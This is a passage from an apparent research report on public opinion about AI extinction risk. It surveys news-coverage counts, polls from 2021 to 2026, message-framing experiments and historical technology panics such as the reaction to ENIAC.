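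Magalhães thinks journalists ended up serving the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. This is an interpretation that no count of positive and negative articles could settle, but it does explain how one article can be both alarmist and credulous. A reporter who writes that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone has accepted what the companies claim about its power. The heads of three laboratories signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, so any journalist who reported it without question was both relying on industry sources and spreading alarm.

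Critics can also disagree because some are thinking of the share of AI articles that mention extinction and others of the number. If the share is 3%, a newspaper that prints 100 AI articles a year prints three that mention extinction. If the newspaper increases its AI coverage 25-fold, about as much as Shen's measure grew at The Wall Street Journal, it prints 75, or more than one a week. The share is the same, but a reader would be right to feel that the subject had become much harder to avoid.

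Headlines and full texts can also give different results. In 2014 the BBC put Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of mankind in a headline, but the article also quoted someone who expected people to stay in charge. A coder who read the whole article might call it mixed, but one who read only the headline would not. According to Vicsek and colleagues, so many articles appeared after ChatGPT that most researchers analysed only headlines or parts of articles, and some of them found more emphasis on risk than before. Nielsen mentions early work on British headlines in which promises of solutions alternated with warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". Part of the apparent increase in emphasis on risk since 2022 may therefore come from a change in what researchers read. Full-text counts can mislead too, because one sentence about extinction near the end is enough to put an article in the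 existential category.

Averages also hide the weeks people remember. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 AI articles a week. In an ordinary week one of them mentions extinction, but for two weeks after a shocking event half of them do. Over the year this comes to 150 articles out of 5,200, or 2.9%, close to the figure from the 27 countries. Communication researchers call such a burst a *media storm* and have found that storms can strongly influence public and political debate. People who disagree about whether the coverage is alarming or calm may be thinking of different weeks.

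Shen's series ends later than the others, but still eight months before Coxon resigned. Nearly all of these studies cover written news, whereas many people heard about him on X or on television. September 2026 was very probably a media storm, so researchers would have to code the quieter months before and after it as well to find out whether the press had become more alarmist by then.

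## What opinion surveys show about public concern

The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI that high. Roughly two-thirds of the people who ranked AI in their top two therefore did not think extinction likely and must have had other reasons for their choice, though the fraction is rough because the 6% were only about 180 people.

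Headlines often mix up believing that AI could end humanity, worrying about it, and ranking it above other issues. Pollsters have tracked worry most regularly.

### Worry from 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest result, from June 2026. The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), and several smaller polls have repeated the question.

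| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% (December) |
| 2025 | 50% | 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 45% (April) |

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's series came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In those months millions of people tried ChatGPT, and the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction all made news, so the data cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings. Concern has since levelled off among people aged 30 and over but has kept rising among younger adults. The question is also so broad that a parent who dislikes chatbots doing homework and an engineer who expects human extinction would both choose "more concerned than excited".

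Worry about extinction was no higher in April 2026 than in April 2023, despite the Bletchley summit, *AI 2027*, a bestseller and a great deal of donors' money in between. It dipped to 36% in December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good similarly fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. If campaigners or the press had been steadily increasing public fear, the figures should have kept rising, though worry might have fallen further without their efforts.

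YouGov's first wave came less than two weeks after the pause letter, so it may have measured concern at a peak, and it has no baseline from before ChatGPT. YouGov also has a British series that began before ChatGPT. In 2016, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI when asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden increase of 10 points after six years of tracking, and linked it to ChatGPT and that year's warnings.

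### 53% or 16%

In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" (reported in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 2025). Two months earlier, YouGov (2025) had asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI were chosen by 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

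Both results can be right. Someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to destroy humanity, but that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are even more likely to, counts in the 53% but not the 16%. In October, respondents did not have to compare AI with anything, while in August they had to leave out most dangers. Neither figure is the share of Americans who expect to die because of AI.

Some of the 53% probably had no firm view. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely, though the statements nearly contradict each other. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers, especially on subjects they have thought little about. In a 2023 poll, YouGov found that 44% of Americans considered AI at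 least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% gave the same answer about an alien invasion.

Survey results also depend on the answer options. Public First, a research firm in London, polled 2,064 Americans for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But "moderate" could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a hundred to another. Without the people who chose that answer, the total is 37%. A month later, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of extinction in a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is fairly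 close to the 37% who gave similar answers in the Politico poll.

Naming a danger can also make people take it more seriously. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly less than the 45% who were concerned about AI in April 2026. The gap could be chance, but the first figure ought to have been well above the second, because "a technology" covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. Wording does not always make a difference, though. In 2023, YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, and support ranged only from 58% to 61%.

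Together, these polls suggest that between a quarter and somewhat over a third of Americans think AI is likely to cause human extinction, or see a serious risk that it will. A little under half say they are at least somewhat concerned.

### Where AI ranks

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than others, including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so the low ranking does not mean that people were happy about the technology.

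Such a ranking may understate how much AI matters to people. Someone who chooses unemployment may be thinking of AI, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as part of a wider system that already works against them. A rise in AI's own rank would also be hard to interpret, because people worried about jobs might have switched from choosing unemployment to choosing AI.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post on why so few people act on this fear, emphasizes that AI was not among the 16 national worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey. This is poor evidence because Gallup chose the list, so respondents could not pick AI. The post gives better evidence when it cites a march through King's Cross in London in February 2026. About 300 people came to what PauseAI described as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

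Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. The researchers conclude that warnings of extinction got the press's attention but didn't make the public interested in taking action.

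The figures for "AI extinction" are weak support for this. Few people would type that phrase, and somebody who had just read about Hinton would probably search for his name. People can also worry about something without looking it up. Comparing searches for "AI regulation" across events gives stronger evidence, because the phrase stayed the same, and interest in it rose after deaths but not after open letters. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues were arguing for campaigns about everyday harms, and their data end almost a year before Jacob Coxon resigned.

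### Before and after Coxon

The closest comparison of opinion before and after the warnings of September 2026 comes from Reuters/Ipsos polls, which had asked about AI's effect on society since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36% called the effect negative in August and 39% in the four days to 20 September. The September figure was the highest so far, but that poll had 1,277 respondents, and chance alone could produce a 3-point rise between samples of about that size. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

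Politico's 63% does not show that belief in the danger "rose on cue" that month, as the blog SmarterArticles says, because the blog gives no earlier result for the same question. Yahoo's 53% comes from a question with different answer options. YouGov described worry as rising in the United States, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and in Britain, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

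According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Polls three years apart cannot show how much of the rise among liberals came in one week, but some of it probably came earlier, because 52% of Democrats were already concerned in YouGov's (2026) April poll.

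The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found a large shift when it interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Across its full samples, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, not a significant change. Opinion on data centres moved about four times as far in those four months as the Reuters figure did in September, and it did so before Coxon had posted anything. This supports the everyday account, but it also suggests that people can come to oppose data centres without changing their minds about AI.

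### Who worries, and about what

In the five countries Seismic surveyed, women and people on lower incomes were markedly more worried about AI's negative effects. The differences are smaller for concern about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 50% of women and 40% of men thought AI's effects on society would be negative, but 46% of women and 45% of men were concerned that it would end the human race. Only 24% of people in households with less than $50,000 a year expected positive effects on society, compared with 44% of those with $100,000 or more. Their concern about extinction differed much less, at 49% and 43%. Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study of 16 concerns about AI in the United States found that demographic factors accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's concern.

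Experience with AI seems to make people less worried that it will harm the country but more worried that it will end humanity. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of frequent users were concerned about the end of humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used AI tools. The years and questions differ, so this contrast is only suggestive. It gives some support to the evidence account, since frequent users see more of what AI can do. However, people who had worked in the technology industry were hardly more likely than other Americans to fear that a technology would end the human race.

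Party differences in concern about AI have changed since 2021. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited from 2021, when Joe Biden was president, but that the parties were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Donald Trump had by then called the warnings a hoax. Supporters of the party out of power seem more willing to worry, though two presidents are too few to establish this. Some polls also show little or no party split. In Politico's poll, 17% of each candidate's voters said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll taken in mid-September, reports that views did not closely follow party or age.

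Americans are more worried about AI in daily life than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). They stand out less on the risk of extinction. Public First put the Politico questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and 55% to 65%, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk, according to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (irtafax, 2026). An average of 12% answered "almost certainly", compared with 17% in the United States. YouGov found a higher share of Britons concerned in December 2025, at 75%, but it asked whether AI could eventually pose "a threat to humanity", which might mean much less than extinction.

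When surveys ask people about several dangers, extinction comes well down the list. In the ABC poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. People had recently read about hacking, the most widely feared risk, after the Hugging Face attack that summer. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that 81% of adults thought AI would make it difficult to tell whether news was fake, and 77% expected companies or others to use personal data without consent. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic effects, especially on the young and on entry-level jobs.

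These worries tend to occur together. CBS News found that Americans who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who said his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, which he said people relate to, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. A survey question about only extinction or only jobs would have missed part of his concern.

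### The people who build it

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran the largest survey of AI researchers about human extinction. They contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more.

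Researchers were also sensitive to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about the same outcome, but only where it resulted from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. This was higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Given this inconsistency, the percentages are best read as a sign of how seriously specialists take the danger rather than as measurements of its likelihood.

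Most researchers are still much more hopeful than the public. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Researchers tend to see a small chance of catastrophe but are optimistic about everything else, while the public is gloomy about jobs, privacy and children and less sure what to think about extinction. The public therefore can't have simply adopted the researchers' opinions.

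The researchers' answers count against the claim that only a small, paid group believes in the danger. Most of those who replied worked in mainstream AI, and in a smaller survey in 2016, before most of the donors' spending, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. But AI Impacts belongs to the AI safety community and has received money from Open Philanthropy, and researchers who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Some had presumably also read Bostrom. Even if they all reached the view independently, donors could still have paid to publicize it.

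In Politico's September poll, according to SmarterArticles, about half of Americans thought that the AI leaders who issued warnings believed them. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least about one American in eight must have seen such a risk without being convinced that those leaders were sincere.

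## What experiments show about the effect of messages

Polls cannot separate the effect of the first big warnings about AI from the effect of ChatGPT. Comparing people who read the warnings with people who didn't would not help much, because those who click on a story about extinction may already have been more worried. In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign what each person reads. If enough people take part, the groups will be similar on average in age, politics, existing fears and even traits nobody thought to measure. When the group that read about extinction then gives more worried answers than the others, the cause must be either the text or chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

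### The distraction argument

The AI ethics community complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from present-day harms. This complaint assumes that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, and people look to one another to see what is worth worrying about. On this view, time spent on a catastrophe that may never happen is taken from biased software, deepfakes or surveillance, which have victims now.

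In a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint is older than ChatGPT. One expert interviewed earlier for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books contained "wonderful stories" about how advanced AI might emerge, and that these stories made the subject easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk.

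If the argument holds for ordinary readers, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present-day harms. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that only their content would differ.

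Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how far the existential headlines moved the average rating, compared with no headlines. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look true by chance even if headlines had no effect.

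| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
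| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven comparisons for immediate harm were also positive, though only one was significant. The exception, in Study 2, was the largest difference in the table. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). Study 3, which was larger and took place three weeks later, found a small change in the other direction, so the drop was probably due to chance. But half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American, so reading about extinction could still distract people in Britain from immediate harms.

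Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps many gave a high impact score to any serious harm.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results, which show no consistent distraction rather than no distraction at all. Hoes is more careful in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The paper is still the best evidence on the distraction argument, and it counts against the argument as a claim about readers. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the argument, praised the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed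 his mind more than a year before it appeared.

### Legislators, editors and funders

A reader can rate both extinction and other harms from AI 8 out of 10, but a committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant left has to choose between them. Extinction could therefore crowd out other harms among legislators, editors and funders even if no reader's views change. Hoes and Gilardi did not study these groups.

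Some of what happened in 2023 fits this reply. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four discussions about risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Other cases fit less well. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as severe risks. The House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics groups, awarded Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, after the open letters. In the 27-country count, only one in 14 articles on AI harms mentioned extinction,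 so it can't have taken much space from other harms.

None of these cases has a control group. The Ford Foundation may have decided on its grant before that spring's warnings, or might have given more without them.

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran an experiment on American state legislators in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control emails gave only the think tank's background. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. According to the researchers' article for LSE (2024), legislators of both parties responded as well to emails about the ethics of AI as to emails about its economics.

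This experiment compared messages about ethics with messages about economics, not extinction, so it tests the distraction argument only indirectly. It does show that present-day harms could hold legislators' interest alongside economic competition, which got far more AI news coverage than extinction did.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners have a different worry, that people will hear messages about extinction and do nothing. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, whose earlier survey found AI low among people's priorities, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method made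 people choose between messages, whereas on Hoes and Gilardi's scales they could give everything a high score.

Messages about jobs were the most effective, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to reject messages on inequality and mental health, and existential risk ranked last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so a single sentence could affect the ranking. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was neutral.

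Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about existential risk performed poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, and may dismiss a message that contains one. They also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling, so a story about AI that rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, they find it hard to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, such as an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced. The loss of a child is easier to relate to because any parent can imagine it.

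The message test did not examine these reasons, and its results fit the first one poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. Research on other subjects gives some support to the third reason. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments, on science funding and the cybersecurity of satellites, in which participants explored long-term risks through a simulation tailored to them. The simulations made the risks feel closer than an expert's text did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally vary). Their effect on attitudes to policy was less consistent, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

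The test compared messages only with one another, so existential risk may still persuade some people despite coming last. Participants judged for themselves what would move them, and did not have to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce fewer petition signatures than its score suggests.

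Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the subject. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They want the public to demand regulation and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to make such warnings look weak. But Seismic's survey had already pointed to jobs and relationships as the way to reach people, so the result confirmed a strategy the team favoured.

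### Who changes their mind

An early experiment on how articles frame AI found almost no effect. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, gave each student in a sample from an American university one of four articles. The first used a *social progress* frame, in which AI makes life better, and the second used a *Pandora's box* frame, in which scientists release something they can't control. The third used both frames and the last used neither. The article with both frames produced stronger positive emotions, but the frames had no other discernible effect on the students' feelings or opinions, including how much they worried about AI. Because the study measured so many outcomes, this one effect may be due to chance. The students' written answers suggested that their picture of AI was influenced a good deal by threatening computers and killer robots in films, so an article about runaway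 science may have added little.

A later experiment, for a master's degree at Oxford, found clearer effects. Johanna, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also the most supportive of a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful article increased it at least as much as the frightening one, apparently because readers found it more credible and thought regulation would work. Each tone was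 tested with only one article, so other differences between the articles could explain these results, and Johanna admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance as thinking or making decisions, changes readers' views of it. The wording had little effect. But 97 of the 815 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks and major harms, and came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which could account for part of the drop in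 faith. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is firmer.

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience, in which 89 of about 180 people answered both before and after the talk. These 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and their average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This is weak evidence about the public because an audience that starts at about 50% is very unusual. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in answer to a similar question. The study also had no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker.

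Responses within the audience varied with how familiar people already were with the subject. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Experts' opinions also barely changed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, whichever of four randomly assigned texts they read. Three of the texts were warnings about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. But only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

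The experiments in *The As-If Machine* had similar results. Participants changed their attitudes more on satellites than on science funding, perhaps because they already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If AI follows this pattern, a warning in early 2023 would have changed more minds than the same warning in 2026.

People may also respond more to an incident than to a famous name. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described the Hugging Face attack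 instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and a catastrophe no longer sounded far-fetched to them.

This supports the evidence account and counts against the idea that company heads are especially good at frightening the public. But Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and it also changed more than the story between rounds. For example, the second script acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. The new story was probably the main cause, since it replaced the argument that had failed, but a randomised test could show how much it contributed.

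### From one sitting to years of news

Most of these researchers measured opinions soon after a single reading, so their data cannot show how long the effects last. Hou and colleagues note that small effects might also build up with repeated exposure, which a single session cannot show. The polls give little sign of such a build-up, since worry about extinction was no higher in 2026 than in 2023.

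Participants also had to read what the researchers gave them. Outside the experiments, they might have skipped it, or seen Jensen Huang dismiss it in the next post. Many of Hoes and Gilardi's participants, including those in the control groups, must already have come across the pause letter or Geoffrey Hinton's warnings by February 2024. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and the first ones people saw may have had a larger effect.

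Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its users differ from the general population in age and education, and experienced survey-takers may guess what a researcher hopes to find. This second problem is worst when there is no control group and the question invites one answer. In a pilot study by Wilson, a campaigner for a mass movement on AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then reported that they had become more concerned. Some of them surely had, but others may have said so to please the researcher.

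Few of the experiments recorded what people did. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their 19 outcomes, but their main results concern opinions. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023), an online experiment on climate policy with about 6,000 people, shows why the difference matters. Information about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law, did not lead people to do more for the cause. A short fictional film about climate campaigners, a loose backstory to the law, increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19% and information-gathering about climate marches by 54%.

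The film also strengthened people's belief that governments respond to citizens. Few warnings about AI are designed to do this. The nearest equivalent in the AI experiments is Johanna's hopeful article, which told readers that people were already working to reduce the risk. Its readers were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI in the next six months, but Johanna did not check whether they did.

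## How earlier concerns about technology compare

New technologies have worried people before, and historians often know how those worries ended. They can follow an old concern for decades, which no experiment allows. People also often cite the old cases in reply to those who fear AI, saying that earlier generations were afraid of novels, radio and computers and nothing came of it.

### Two cycles

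Around 1970 Americans suddenly began to care about pollution, although it had not suddenly got worse. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) explained this with an *issue-attention cycle* of five stages. In the first, a problem alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public takes little notice. In the second, often after dramatic events, people discover the problem and feel confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the cause, as drivers do from the cars that produce smog. In the fourth, some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening or boring, and interest declines as a newer issue takes over. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies created when interest was highest keep operating.

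Downs expected this course for problems with three features: only a minority suffers from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not intrinsically exciting, or no longer are. Some present-day harms of AI, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, fit this description. Human extinction does not, because it would harm everyone and the prospect has always been exciting.

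The timing only partly fits Downs's cycle. Attention to AI risk jumped in 2023, and Britain's AI institute outlasted the summit where the government presented it. But worry in Pew's polls stayed near its 2023 level instead of fading, and attention jumped again in 2026. Downs allowed for revivals, which makes his cycle hard to refute. He also thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, but AI systems became more capable as attention grew.

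Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, deals mainly with fears for children. One of her examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. Preston likened their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Orben describes four stages. A technology spreads quickly and adults connect it with a problem they already worry about, such as youth violence. Politicians gain by taking a stand, but leave it to scientists to find a solution. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the questions asked about the previous technology. Before they have good answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

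She cites Senator Estes Kefauver, who investigated Superman in 1954 and later ran for president, as an example of a politician who gained. The example is poor because Kefauver had already run in 1952, after televised hearings on organised crime made him famous. Her account of the research is more convincing, since scientists asked much the same questions about radio, comics, television, video games and social media.

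Orben complains that research comes too late to help, though she does not claim that the worries were baseless. She cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive. Her cycle fits the worry about children and chatbots well. It fits fear of superintelligence less well, because the critics she describes usually worry about the effect on other people, while people who fear extinction believe they would die too.

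If unfamiliarity causes such fears, experience should reduce them. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, connect people's judgements of technology with a preference for the status quo. So far, AI does not fit the unfamiliarity explanation well, since young adults use it heavily and have become more concerned about it.

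### Electronic brains and the end of work

In February 1946 reporters in Philadelphia watched ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer built for the American army, calculate the path of a shell in 20 seconds, faster than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to fly it. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the machine. Many called it a brain or a robot, and one newspaper wrote of a "mathematical Frankenstein".

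The people who knew the ENIAC computer best tried to calm the public reaction to it. Its co-inventor John Mauchly explained that it spared scientists tedious calculation but did not replace original thought. The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times in London to object to the headline "An Electronic Brain". Newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic kept using the phrase.

Martin believes that these headlines shaped public opinion for decades. In surveys from 1963 to 1991, a significant number of people still agreed, for example, that there was no limit to what computers could do. But the first survey came 17 years after the headlines, by which time people had come across computers in films and at work. Nobody had asked such questions before 1946. The headlines also expressed more admiration than fear.

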